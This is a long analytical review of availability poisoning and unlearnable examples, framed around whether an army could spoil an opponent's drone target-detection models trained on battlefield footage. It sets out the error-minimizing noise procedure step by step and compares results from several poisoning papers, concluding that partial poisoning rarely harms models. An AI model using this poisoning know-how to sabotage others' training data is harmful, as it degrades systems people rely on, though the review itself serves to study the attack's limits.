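# Availability poisoning and unlearnable imagery as a way to deny an opponent a working image model

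## What it means to deny an opponent a working image model

Availability poisoning, sometimes called indiscriminate poisoning, alters training data so that the resulting model performs poorly in general, not only on a few chosen inputs. The research closest to the military question is on unlearnable examples, which are correctly labelled images altered so that a model trained on them learns little that carries over to unaltered images. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, proposed them as a privacy tool for people who post photographs of themselves and do not want those photographs used to train a stranger's face-recognition system.

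Armies have the same complaint on a larger scale. Drones film their vehicles, and the side that flies the drones trains target-finding models on the footage. An army that knows this could try to shape what the cameras record, in the hope that the models come out bad. That army is the attacker. The side that collects the images, labels them and trains the model is the trainer. (Papers on unlearnable examples often call the attacker the "defender", because they have in mind somebody defending their own data.)

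### From footage to a model

Ukraine runs a pipeline of this kind and has publicly described parts of it. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* that thousands of cameras and infrared sensors across the battlefield gather the raw material. This material goes to Avengers Labs, a government platform for training models. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that the platform holds 5 million annotated frames, most of them from the country's DELTA combat system, and continually receives more. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones.

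A developer then decides what the weapon is to hit and picks out thousands or tens of thousands of images of that type of target, according to *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ*, an article by the news agency UNIAN relaying a New York Times report. The platform's menu has entries such as tanks in winter and trucks at night. Somebody also has to label the images by marking where each object is in the frame and recording what it is. The trainer supplies these labels as the answers the model has to reproduce.

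Developers rarely train an image model from scratch. In *AutoDetect*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) write that military developers are adopting pretrained models (networks already trained on other data) and open datasets because working without them is extremely slow and sometimes impossible. Developers then fine-tune the pretrained model by training it further on a smaller set of images for their task. Fine-tuning is one of the listed uses of Brave1 Dataroom, a second Ukrainian platform. Hubina (2026) reports in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies train AI on combat data via Brave1 Dataroom* that over 100 companies have access to it.

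For each image, the network gives a probability to every possible label, and the training loss measures how far that output is from the trainer's label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −ln(p) for one image, where p is the probability given to the correct label. A network that gives "tank" a probability of 90% for a photograph of a tank has a loss of about 0.11; at 5%, the loss is about 3. The training program goes over the images many times, adjusting the network's internal weights in whatever direction lowers the average loss. An image whose loss is already near zero barely changes the weights, and error-minimizing noise, the pixel change that Huang and colleagues devised, artificially lowers the loss to that level.

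A low training loss shows only that the network fits the images it trained on. To find out whether it can handle new ones, the trainer sets aside some labelled images, the held-out set, and measures the share that the finished model gets right, called the test accuracy. Detectors have to find an object in the frame before they classify it, so accuracy alone is not enough to assess them. UNIAN reports that developers on Avengers Labs judge models by false alarms and missed targets. A model that does well enough goes into a drone's fire-control computer. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine describes two common uses. In one, an operator acquires the target and the drone steers itself through the final stage. In the other, the drone enters an assigned area and finds a target by itself.

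The ministry also says that its own detector, trained on this data, finds 70% of all enemy targets and processes more than 100,000 video streams a month. It gives no false-alarm rate, so the 70% figure is at best a partial measure of performance. Still, it gives a rough standard for a "working" model, since a detector that misses three targets in ten is in service. An attacker who lowers an opponent's accuracy by only two or three percentage points has therefore done little to deny it a working model.

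### Where denial sits among poisoning attacks

The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies poisoning by the attacker's goal. Availability poisoning degrades the model on all samples. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on only a small number of samples picked in advance, such as photographs of one headquarters. Backdoor poisoning makes the model err only when a mark chosen by the attacker appears in the picture. The attacker must get that mark into the training images and later into the scene where the opponent is using the model.

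The difference matters in testing, where a backdoored model can pass because ordinary test images do not carry the mark. Availability poisoning usually shows in the standard accuracy figures, as NIST points out. Liezenga and colleagues likewise expect developers who test a military detector extensively to notice if it fails completely on one class. An attacker who wants to deny the opponent a working model may still achieve this for a time, because a trainer who knows that the model is bad still lacks a good one. But the poor test results also give the trainer a reason to look for the bad images and retrain.

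An attack on a single type of vehicle does not fit neatly into these categories. NIST has a separate term, subpopulation poisoning, for attacks on a whole group of samples, while Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, call poisoning targeted when it affects only certain classes. If a model can no longer recognize one type of vehicle but still recognizes the others, the effect resembles availability poisoning confined to one class. Whether this denies the opponent a working model depends on how much the opponent needed to recognize that type of vehicle.

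Experiments also differ in how much of the training set the attacker can change and how far each image can be altered. In the line of research that includes Lu and colleagues, the attacker adds a small fraction of corrupted images to a clean set, while in the unlearnable-example setting the attacker may change the entire set. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*, observe that added poison usually has no limit on how far it departs from a natural image, which makes it easier to spot, whereas a typical unlearnable example keeps every pixel value within 8 steps of the original on a scale of 255. An army under observation controls neither the whole training set nor the pixels, so no result from either line applies to it directly.

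### The attacker's two limits

The attacker can influence the training set only through what the opponent's cameras record. It cannot edit the image files or write the labels. Liezenga and colleagues rule out invisible pixel noise as a realistic threat to a military because strict security protects both the data and the imaging equipment. In their view, the attacker can still place a physical object in the scene. A pattern on a vehicle, for example, enters the training set at whatever distance, angle and light the drone captured it in. Huang and colleagues assumed an attacker with much more access. Theirs had full access to its own images before anyone collected them, though it could not access the rest of the training set or influence the training process.

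NIST calls poisoning clean-label when the attacker controls training examples but not their labels. Its example is malware detection, where an attacker can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or other outside methods determine the labels. Battlefield imagery is similar because the attacker can influence what the images show, but someone else labels them. Those labels are usually correct, but a labeller who mistakes a decoy for a real tank will assign a wrong one without the attacker changing any labels. Experiments on unlearnable examples do not cover that case because all their labels are correct.

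The other limit is quantity, because only some of the collected images show scenes that the attacker arranged. In *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine mentions frames from tens of thousands of combat flights, and no army can stage the view for all of them.

In an invented example, a trainer has 50,000 labelled images of many kinds of vehicle, and 500 of them show one type, T. The attacker staged 450 of those 500. The other 50 show T in ordinary circumstances, and all the labels are correct. The attacker's overall share is 0.9% (450 of 50,000), and its class share is 90% (450 of 500).

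Both percentages describe the same 450 photographs, so a claim about how much poison an attack needs means little unless readers know which percentage it uses. Some papers use a different measure. Lu and colleagues divide the amount of poison by the amount of clean data, which gives 0.91% overall (450 images against 49,550) and 900% within type T (450 against 50).

The staged share also depends on which images the developer selects. In the full Avengers Labs set of 5 million frames, 450 staged images would be 0.009%. If a developer selected only the images of T, for a weapon meant to hit T, nine-tenths of the set would be staged. The attacker can't control this choice and may never learn what it was. Rare vehicle types therefore seem more exposed, since a few hundred staged photographs can make up most of a small class but a negligible share of a large one.

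### Wasted images and harmful images

Even if the staged images work as the attacker hoped and the model gains nothing from them, it can still learn from the 50 ordinary photographs of T and the set's images of other vehicles. It should do about as well as a model trained only on the 49,550 ordinary images, whose accuracy is the clean-only baseline.

Altered images are wasted if they leave the trainer's model at the baseline, and harmful if they pull it below the baseline, because the trainer would have done better without them. The table illustrates the difference with invented accuracies for the example.

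| Training set | All images | Images of T | Accuracy on unaltered images of T (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs in place of the 450 staged ones | 50,000 | 500 | 90% |
| Staged images thrown away (clean-only baseline) | 49,550 | 50 | 70% |
| Staged images kept, and wasted | 50,000 | 500 | 70% |
| Staged images kept, and harmful | 50,000 | 500 | 40% |

The attack's effect is best measured against a model trained without the 450 staged scenes, rather than against the top row, which shows the model the trainer wanted. The model trained on the harmful images scores 50 points below the top row, but 20 of those points come from having fewer usable photographs of T and would have been lost even if the drones had never captured those scenes. The staging itself caused the other 30. In the wasted case it caused no loss, though comparing with the top row would suggest a loss of 20.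 Huang and colleagues made the right comparison when they altered only part of a training set, training one network on the mixture and another on the clean part alone.

Either side can also produce the baseline by its own choice. A trainer who identifies the staged images can delete them and return to 70%, so any drop below that lasts only until the trainer detects them. The attacker can hold the opponent to 70% by keeping those vehicles out of sight, so the military proposals have to be compared with plain hiding. Staged images that merely fail to improve the model give the attacker no advantage over hiding, as far as the opponent's training set is concerned.

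Poisoned images that are merely useless for training can still help the attacker. If 50 photographs are too few to recognise T, spoiling the other 450 is enough to deny the class, but if a pretrained network needs only 50, the attacker has achieved almost nothing. The effect also depends on what the drones would have recorded otherwise. An attacker that alters vehicles which would have appeared on camera anyway deprives the opponent of 450 good images. One that drives extra vehicles into view deprives the opponent of nothing, and helps the opponent if the images turn out to be partly useful (giving an accuracy of 80%, say, between the baseline and the top row).

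Screening the training data also affects harmful and wasted images differently. NIST describes an early method that tests each training sample and excludes it if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. Such a filter can only catch harmful images, because a wasted image leaves the accuracy unchanged. The wasted image stays in the set and takes up some storage and computing time.

The trainer has to measure accuracy for each class separately. Type T makes up 1% of the images, so in a test set with the same mix, a fall from 70% to 40% on T lowers overall accuracy by 0.3 points, which could easily pass for chance. The source of the test images also matters. Yu and colleagues define the attacker's success by the model's errors on clean data, but if the trainer draws the held-out set from the same collection, about 90 of every 100 test images of T will be staged. A model that recognised T only by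 some feature of the staging would score about 90% on them. Such a feature, called a shortcut, predicts the label in the training images but stops doing so once the attacker sends out vehicles without it. Testing on fresh footage from a sector that the attacker had not prepared would expose the fault before the model went into service.

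## Error-minimizing noise when every training image is altered

Huang and colleagues ran their main experiments under the easiest conditions for an attacker. Every training image carries the noise, so the trainer has no ordinary photographs to learn from, and the test images are all unaltered. No army will get these conditions, but they are still the right place to start because they show what the noise does during training, and a method that failed here would have little chance if only one image in a hundred were altered.

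### Two searches with one aim

Ordinary training searches for network weights, written θ, that make the average loss small. Huang and colleagues added a search over the noise, written δ, that pulls in the same direction:

min over θ of E[ min over δ of L(f′(x + δ), y) ], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is an image, y its correct label, L the cross-entropy loss and E the average over the training images. The source model, f′, is a network with weights θ that the attacker trains only to make the noise. The final condition means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. For small images ε was 8/255, the usual 8 steps of brightness, and for the larger photographs of ImageNet, a standard research collection, it was 16/255.

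The formula resembles that of adversarial training, a way of hardening networks against manipulated pictures, but its inner search has the opposite goal. In adversarial training, the inner search looks for the noise that makes the loss as large as possible, and the outer search trains the network to cope with it. With error-minimizing noise, both searches reduce the loss.

The attacker alternates between solving the two problems. The following procedure makes a separate pattern for each training image in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as ship, truck and frog.

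1. The source model trains for 10 steps on images with the current noise added.
2. The attacker then holds the weights fixed and goes through all the images. For each one it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which tells it whether brightening or darkening a given pixel would lower the loss.
3. It moves every pixel value by a tenth of ε (0.8 on the 255 scale) in the direction that lowers the loss, and pulls back any value that has strayed past the limit. It does this 20 times per image, which is enough to carry a pixel from one limit to the other. This is projected gradient descent.
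4. It measures how many altered images the source model still gets wrong. If the error rate is 1% or more, it returns to the first step.

The source model gets only a few training steps at a time, which Huang and colleagues say is necessary for finding effective noise. This is probably because a source model trained without that limit would learn the objects themselves. Its loss would then fall without the noise, and the second search would have little loss left to reduce.

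Sample-wise noise uses a separate pattern for each image, so CIFAR-10 needs 50,000 patterns. Class-wise noise uses one pattern for all the images of a class, so ten are enough. To make them, the attacker takes a single gradient step per image and adds up the changes in the pattern for that class, stopping once the error rate is below 10%. Huang and colleagues made the patterns from only a fifth of the training images and then added them to the whole training set. This took about 10% of the time of an ordinary training run, against 60% for sample-wise noise. A class-wise pattern can also be added to images taken later. This makes class-wise noise more like a paint scheme shared by all vehicles of one type, though Huang and colleagues warn that a repeated pattern is easier to expose.

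### Results with no clean images

The trainer's network in the table is ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier that was also the source model. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Each cell gives the accuracy on unaltered test images, first after training on the original set and then after training on the altered one.

| Training set | Accuracy by guessing | Sample-wise noise | Class-wise noise |
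|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (10 classes) | about 10% | 96.02% → 8.22% | 95.98% → 9.05% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 10% | 94.77% → 19.93% | 94.95% → 16.42% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 1% | 70.96% → 14.81% | 70.50% → 3.95% |
| ImageNet subset (100 classes) | 1% | 60.42% → 12.20% | 76.52% → 2.70% |

By the standard of the Ukrainian detector that finds 70% of its targets, every one of these models is useless. The two kinds of noise are not equally thorough, however. With 100 classes, class-wise noise brings the network close to guessing, while sample-wise noise leaves it at 12% to 15%, so that some knowledge of the objects has got through. (The two ImageNet baselines differ because the sample-wise runs used only a fifth of the images, to save time.)

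The noise can still work when the trainer and the attacker use different types of network. Huang and colleagues made noise with ResNet-18 and added it to CIFAR-10, and three other types of network trained on those images reached only 13% to 29% accuracy. The attacker can also make the noise without the trainer's images. In another test, the researchers made it entirely from ImageNet, using classes that looked like those in CIFAR-10, such as zebra for horse, ox for deer and hummingbird for bird. Adding this noise to CIFAR-10 cut the accuracy of three different networks to around 10%.

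The researchers also tested face verification, in which a system decides whether two photographs show the same person. They measured performance by the area under the curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A model trained on ordinary face images scored 0.9975. A model trained on a set in which every image was altered, using noise made from photographs of 100 other people, scored 0.5321.

The comparison with random noise is more telling than any of these figures. When each image had its own random noise, the network learned almost as well as it did without noise. When all the images of a class shared one random pattern, accuracy on unaltered images collapsed after about the 15th pass through the training set. Although nobody had optimized the shared pattern, it did harm because it always came with the same label.

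### A shortcut in place of the object

Huang and colleagues gave different explanations for why their two kinds of noise work. Class-wise noise is correlated with the label, so a network can lower its training loss by learning the noise pattern and ignoring the rest of the image. They found no explicit correlation with the label in sample-wise noise, and argued that it works because a network has nothing to learn from an image whose loss is already near zero.

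That second explanation cannot be complete. The attacker drives the loss to zero on its own source model, but the trainer uses a different network, which in these experiments usually starts from random weights. With ten classes, such a network gives each label a probability of roughly 10%, so its loss is about −ln(0.1), or 2.3, whether or not the image carries noise. The loss then falls to almost zero during training, so the network must have learned something from the altered images.

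When every training image carries error-minimizing noise, the network learns the noise. The clearest evidence is a test in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023). Zhu, Yu and Gao trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with every image altered, then added the noise from one test image to an image of a different class, so that a photograph of a frog might carry the noise of a truck. The network gave the label of the noise in 99.91% of cases with sample-wise noise and in all cases with class-wise noise. It gave the label of the pictured object in 0.00% of cases with either type. When shown the noise on a plain grey background, it answered correctly every time.

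These networks had therefore learned a shortcut, which a trainer could easily miss. When Zhu and colleagues tested such a network on held-out images that also carried sample-wise noise, it scored 99.99%, but it scored only 10.02% on unaltered images.

The network learns the noise instead of the object because the noise is far simpler. In a 2021 paper later published as *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Da Yu and colleagues found that the noise patterns are almost linearly separable, meaning that a linear model can sort them by class. A linear model is one of the simplest classifiers. For each class, it multiplies every pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the products to get a score, then picks the class with the highest score. Zhu and colleagues showed that the altered images are separable too. A linear model could fit only 46.53% of the original CIFAR-10 training images, but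 it fitted 76.63% with sample-wise noise of at most 1/255, 93.15% with 2/255, and 99.99% with the usual 8/255.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow for random class-wise noise, which moves each pixel value up or down by ε in the same pattern for every image of a class. Suppose the linear model uses the ten noise patterns as its weights. Multiplying a pattern by itself, value by value, and summing the results gives dε², where d is the number of values in an image. On a brightness scale of 0 to 1, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and ε is 8/255, so the pattern of the correct class adds about 3.0 to its own score. The products of two unrelated random patterns mostly cancel out, as do those of a pattern with an ordinary picture, so the noise favours only one class. Zhu and colleagues built this model, and it classified 49,963 of the 50,000 images correctly.

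They also proved that, with N images and C classes, such a set is linearly separable with a probability of at least 1 − NC(2e^(−dε²/18) + e^(−d/32)). For CIFAR-10 this bound is far below zero, so it guarantees nothing and the claim depends on the experiment. The bound is much stronger for large images, and separability is almost certain for 130,000 photographs of 224 by 224 pixels in 100 classes, altered by 16/255. The effect of a fixed pattern can therefore add up over more pixels in high-resolution images, as long as the attacker controls every pixel.

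Sample-wise noise is less specific to each image than its name suggests. Zhu and colleagues compared noise patterns by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two patterns pointing in the same direction and about 0 for two unrelated ones. Pairs from the same class averaged 0.12, and pairs from different classes averaged 0.002. A similarity of 0.12 is small, but it is present across thousands of images, and a linear model can detect it. The attacker's optimization seems to produce something like a class-wise pattern even though the attacker did not specify one.

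The order in which a network learns also matters. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that networks first learn nearly linear functions and only later learn more complicated ones. The network can pick up the noise at that first stage, before it can learn most of what distinguishes a frog from a deer. The original explanation then applies, because once the network has learned this shortcut, its loss is near zero and training does little to adjust the weights towards recognizing the object.

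A model trained on these images learns something about the objects in them before the noise displaces that knowledge. Huang and colleagues reported that accuracy stayed below 23% throughout training, but Zhu and colleagues got higher figures by varying the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, and by recording the best accuracy in a run as well as the final one. ResNet-18 then peaked at 40.80% with sample-wise noise and 49.03% with class-wise noise before falling back to about 10%. A model at 49% is still poor, and a trainer can find that peak only by testing on unaltered images.

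### Other kinds of unlearnable noise

An attacker can also add noise that conflicts with an image's label, unlike error-minimizing noise, which matches it. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl et al., 2021) describes targeted adversarial poisons, which are made using a network that has already learned the classes. The attacker alters a photograph of a dog until that network classifies it as, say, a cat, but keeps the label "dog". A new network trained on such images learns to associate cat-like features with the label "dog" and misclassifies real cats and dogs.

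The evidence on error-maximizing noise, which raises the loss without aiming at a particular wrong class, is mixed. Huang and colleagues found that sample-wise noise of this kind did not stop a network from learning, and concluded that only their own noise worked sample by sample. Zhu and colleagues later trained ResNet-18 on images with error-maximizing noise, made with a method they credit to Fu and colleagues, and it finished at 7.19% accuracy. Huang and colleagues' 2021 conclusion was evidently too broad, and how an attacker makes the noise matters more than whether it raises or lowers the loss.

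Autoregressive noise (Sandoval-Segura et al., 2022) needs no source model. Each class has its own fixed rule, which computes each noise value from its neighbours. Two images of frogs get quite different noise with the same local texture. Although the noise does not help a linear model, a network with only two layers fits it easily, so a shortcut has to be simple but not necessarily linear.

The next table compares the kinds using Zhu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, with every training image altered. DenseNet-121 is another standard image classifier.

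| Noise | Training images a linear model can fit | Training images a two-layer network can fit | Label follows the noise when it conflicts with the image | Final accuracy, ResNet-18 | Final accuracy, DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.53% | 57.33% | – | – | – |
| Random, class-wise | 100.0% | 99.13% | 100.0% | 11.02% | 80.63% |
| Error-minimizing, class-wise | 100.0% | 99.66% | 100.0% | 10.01% | 11.61% |
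| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 99.99% | 99.77% | 99.91% | 10.09% | 10.05% |
| Autoregressive | 46.96% | 96.75% | 99.53% | 17.18% | 82.51% |

The last column shows that results on one network may not hold on another. Random class-wise noise and autoregressive noise both ruin ResNet-18, but DenseNet-121 learns the objects despite them. Error-minimizing noise works on both, so the optimization gives the attacker more reliability across networks it did not choose. That reliability is limited. On a vision transformer, a newer design, accuracy was 26.22% with class-wise error-minimizing noise, and the highest accuracy at any point in any run was 63.42%.

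### Developments since 2021

These experiments are now old for this field. In *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat error-minimizing noise as the field's starting point and count nearly all the work of 2021 and 2022 as work on images. From 2023, researchers extended the idea to text, audio, brain recordings and the point clouds used in 3D recognition. Most methods still keep the change too small for a person to notice. Some drop that limit, which makes the noise harder to remove but easier to see.

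A year later, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, sorted the methods into four stages. The first is the optimization of training loss described above. The second uses more knowledge of how the opponent will train. One 2026 addition, BAIT, targets trainers who start from a pretrained model. In the third, designers build the shortcut by hand instead of optimizing it against a network. OPS alters a single pixel, and CUDA applies a different filter to each class. The fourth covers image generators, which artists want to stop from copying their style.

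A few of these methods relax requirements that an army would have trouble meeting. Unlearnable Clusters (2023) is designed for attackers who do not know which labels the trainer will use. T2UE (2025) generates noise from a text description, without access to the images it is meant for, and TUE-V (2025) extends shortcuts to tracking objects in video. But the evidence for these methods comes mostly from the laboratory. In their table of unlearnable examples, Zhang and colleagues list only three methods as tested on outside systems or users, none as in sustained use, and none as physical. The wearable items in their survey, such as printed glasses and a patterned T-shirt, belong to a different family of methods, meant to fool recognition systems that are already trained.

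### What the experiments grant the attacker

An army trying to repeat the 2021 result would lack most of the conditions that made it possible, starting with control over the pixels. The researchers added the noise to the image files after the pictures were taken, so the pixel values used in training were exactly the ones they had set, apart from routine cropping, flipping and rotation. An army that paints a pattern on a vehicle can't be sure what pixel values the pattern will produce, and the pattern covers only the part of the frame that the vehicle fills.

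On the second point, a smaller test by Huang and colleagues confined class-wise noise to a square patch placed at random in each CIFAR-10 image. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels, a quarter of the image, reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 19.19%. With a patch of 8 by 8, one-sixteenth of the image, accuracy was 87.23%, and the model was still usable. The noise in both patches was kept to the faint limit of 8/255, and paint can be more visible than that. The single-pixel method suggests that a strong mark can be very small and still work. But that method also edits the image file, so it is weak evidence about a mark whose size and colour change from one photograph to the next.

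The attacker also knew the labels. Both kinds of noise lower the loss for a particular label, and to make class-wise noise the attacker must know which images the trainer will group together. An army can guess that its tanks will be labelled "tank", but not whether the opponent will split them by model or group them with other armoured vehicles, and a pattern shared across one grouping may not work as a shortcut in another. When Huang and colleagues moved noise from ImageNet's narrow classes to the broader ones of CIFAR-10, networks learned some useful features in the first pass through the data before the noise took effect. The researchers suspected that the difference in breadth was the cause.

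The attacker could alter every training image, which is more than Huang and colleagues assumed in their own description of the problem. This matters because when every image carries the noise, a network that relies on it makes no mistakes in training, so nothing corrects it. If the set also included unaltered photographs, the network could lower its loss on those only by learning to recognize what they show.

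## The same noise when only part of the images are altered

Huang and colleagues also picked a share of the CIFAR-10 training images at random, added error-minimizing noise to them, and trained ResNet-18 on the altered and unaltered images together. They trained a second network on only the unaltered images as the clean-only baseline. With no images altered, accuracy was 94.95%.

| Share altered | Unaltered images left | Clean-only baseline | Mixture, sample-wise noise | Mixture, class-wise noise |
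|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40,000 | 93.75% | 94.38% | 94.24% |
| 40% | 30,000 | 92.56% | 93.10% | 92.99% |
| 60% | 20,000 | 89.77% | 91.90% | 91.10% |
| 80% | 10,000 | 84.30% | 86.85% | 87.23% |
| 100% | 0 | – | 19.93% | 16.42% |

Nearly all of the drop in accuracy occurs between the last two rows. A thousand unaltered photographs per class are enough to keep the model at about 87% accuracy, even when mixed with four times as many altered ones.

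None of the eight mixtures scored below its baseline, and keeping the altered images gave slightly better results than deleting them, so the noise had not made them completely useless. At 80% altered, the 40,000 images with sample-wise noise added 2.55 points. Linear interpolation between the clean-only scores for 10,000 and 20,000 images suggests that about 4,700 more clean images would have added the same amount, so by that measure the noise had removed nearly nine-tenths of the altered images' training value.

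Huang and colleagues did not regard the high accuracy of the mixtures as a failure, because a network trained on the 40,000 altered images alone still learned almost nothing of use. They concluded that people who alter some of their photographs keep those photographs from contributing to the model. That is enough for someone who wants privacy, but an army wants the opponent's model to fail, and a model with 87% accuracy still works.

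### Noise that pushed models below the baseline

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) later tried to make the altered images do harm, using noise that makes an image look like the wrong class to a network. When they altered every CIFAR-10 image, ResNet-18 finished at 6.25% accuracy, which is worse than guessing. When only some of the images were altered, the effect almost disappeared. With 20% altered, accuracy was 93.65% against a baseline of 93.90%, and with half altered it was 92.20% against 92.48%. These gaps are only about a quarter of a point, but the reported variation between runs was under 0.1 points, so the harm is probably real. At 90% altered, the images helped the trainer, giving 85.34% against 82.30%.

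The same researchers repeated the test on ImageNet, with over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The largest drop came when half the images were altered, with accuracy of 61.20% against 62.79%. This may understate what the method can do, because the mixtures appear to use its untargeted version. When every image is altered, that version leaves a model at 36.63% accuracy, while the version that aims at a chosen wrong class brings it down to 1.45%. Still, Fowl and colleagues concluded from both datasets that a trainer would have done just as well by finding and discarding the altered images.

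The strongest evidence of harm comes from *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022), which altered 95% of CIFAR-10. A model trained on only the remaining 2,500 ordinary images reached 74.97% accuracy. Adding the 47,500 images with autoregressive noise lowered this to 62.69%, averaged over four runs with a spread of 5.58 points either way. That is a drop of about 12 points, although the paper's text gives the drop as about 9. On either figure, the altered images reduced accuracy rather than merely failing to improve it, but it took nineteen of them for every ordinary image.

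Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also found harm when only 60% to 80% of the images were altered. All six kinds of noise they compared left the model roughly 2 to 5 points below the baseline. This conflicts with Huang and colleagues' 2021 sample-wise test, where error-minimizing noise at 80% left the model 2.55 points above the baseline, compared with about 3 points below it here. Stronger noise does not explain the difference, because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues limited the total length of the noise (the square root of the summed squares of its pixel changes) to 1, while the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel value allows a length of up to 1.74.

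The baselines may explain part of the disagreement. With 10,000 ordinary images, Huang and colleagues' network reached 84.30%, while the other two groups both report 87.90%. So a change in how the network is trained can move the baseline by 3.6 points, which is more than most of the effects in dispute. The other two groups' identical baselines are also odd, because their models trained on all 50,000 ordinary images scored differently, at 94.56% and 93.62%. This could be a coincidence, but if Sandoval-Segura and colleagues took their baseline from the earlier work, some of the apparent harm would come from comparing two training recipes.

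### Results from 2026

Newer methods work better when every image is altered, but they have not changed the result for mixtures of altered and unaltered images. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested BAIT, their noise for pretrained networks. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with between 10% and 100% of the images altered, averaging five runs. Accuracy was 14.40% with all the images altered, compared with 84.10% with none altered.

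Li and colleagues report that BAIT slightly reduces accuracy "compared to the clean training" when 10%, 20% or 30% of the images are altered. Their figures show that this means the clean-only baseline, not training on the full unaltered set. The drops are 0.07, 0.03 and 0.53 points. The first two are too small to matter, and the third can't be judged because the paper doesn't give the spread between runs. From 40% upwards the altered images helped the trainer, adding 4.31 points at 90%.

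Images altered with older kinds of noise helped the trainer even more. In the same test, with 90% of the images altered, a model trained only on the ordinary images reached 67.57% accuracy. Adding images with error-minimizing noise raised this to 77.28%, and adding images from a 2023 method, Transferable Unlearnable Examples, raised it to 82.97%. The pretrained network had learned from those images almost as if they were unaltered.

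*FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that spreads noise across both the coarse and the fine detail of a picture so that blurring does not remove it. ResNet-18 scored 9.41% on CIFAR-10 when every training image was altered. When 10% to 90% were altered, its score ranged from 1.06 points below to 0.78 points above that of the baseline trained only on the clean images. When the researchers first blurred the training images, the model scored 1.15 to 2.27 points above the baseline on every mixture of clean and altered images.

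Differences of a point mean little in these results. With 10% of the images altered by a rival method, accuracy was 95.78%, more than a point above the 94.66% that Cai and colleagues give for a fully unaltered set, and the noise seems unlikely to have improved the photographs. The results also do not independently confirm the 2021 experiment, because the clean-only and error-minimizing scores at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% altered are identical to Huang and colleagues' figures for class-wise noise.

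The next table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each mixture and its own clean-only baseline. A minus sign means the trainer would have done better without the altered images.

| Noise and training set | Source | 20% altered | 80% altered | 90% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise, CIFAR-10 | Huang and colleagues | +0.63 | +2.55 | – |
| Adversarial, CIFAR-10 | Fowl and colleagues | −0.25 | +0.33 | +3.04 |
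| Adversarial, ImageNet | Fowl and colleagues | −0.70 | +0.76 | +2.63 |
| Autoregressive, CIFAR-10 | Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | – | −4.62 | −4.88 |
| BAIT, CIFAR-10, pretrained network | Li and colleagues | −0.03 | +1.07 | +4.31 |
| FUSE, CIFAR-10 | Cai and colleagues | +0.46 | +0.36 | +0.29 |

At 20% altered, every available result is within a point of the baseline.

### An unlearnable image and a missing one

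The mixtures stay close to the baseline because the shortcut works only on the altered images. Once the network has learned the shortcut, most of the remaining training teaches it to recognize the objects in the ordinary photographs.

The images a network processes in use don't contain the noise, so it has to rely on what it learned from the unaltered photographs. Altering a training image therefore reduces the model's performance about as much as leaving that image out of the training set.

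The rule is only approximate. Networks learn something from the altered images, which would explain the plus signs in the table. The autoregressive result at 95% altered departs from the rule in the other direction, perhaps because a network that can label most images by their noise memorizes many of the others, and so learns less about the objects than it would have from the ordinary images alone.

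The rule also assumes that the altered images replace ordinary ones. If they are added to the ordinary ones instead, the opponent loses nothing, and in most of these experiments it would have gained slightly.

### What missing images cost

If unlearnable images are like missing ones, the clean-only scores give an estimate of how much accuracy a model loses to them. Together these scores form a learning curve, which relates accuracy to the number of training images. The table shows how many percentage points a model loses when part of an ordinary training set is missing. The losses at 20% and 80% come from the experiments. The 0.9% column is an estimate, scaled down in proportion from the loss at 20%.

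| Training set | Source | Accuracy with all images | 0.9% missing (estimate) | 20% missing | 80% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Huang and colleagues | 94.95% | 0.05 | 1.20 | 10.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fowl and colleagues | 94.56% | 0.03 | 0.66 | 6.66 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained network | Li and colleagues | 84.10% | 0.05 | 1.13 | 10.22 |
| ImageNet | Fowl and colleagues | 66.56% | 0.09 | 1.91 | 13.08 |

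The invented army from earlier staged 450 of 50,000 photographs, or 0.9%, and CIFAR-10 also has 50,000 training images. Going by Huang and colleagues' curve, removing 450 of them at random would lower accuracy by about 0.05 percentage points, or five more mistakes on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. The true loss is probably smaller, because learning curves usually flatten as the training set grows. The trainer could not detect a loss this small, because with a test set of this size and 95% accuracy, the standard error from the choice of test images alone is about 0.2 points.

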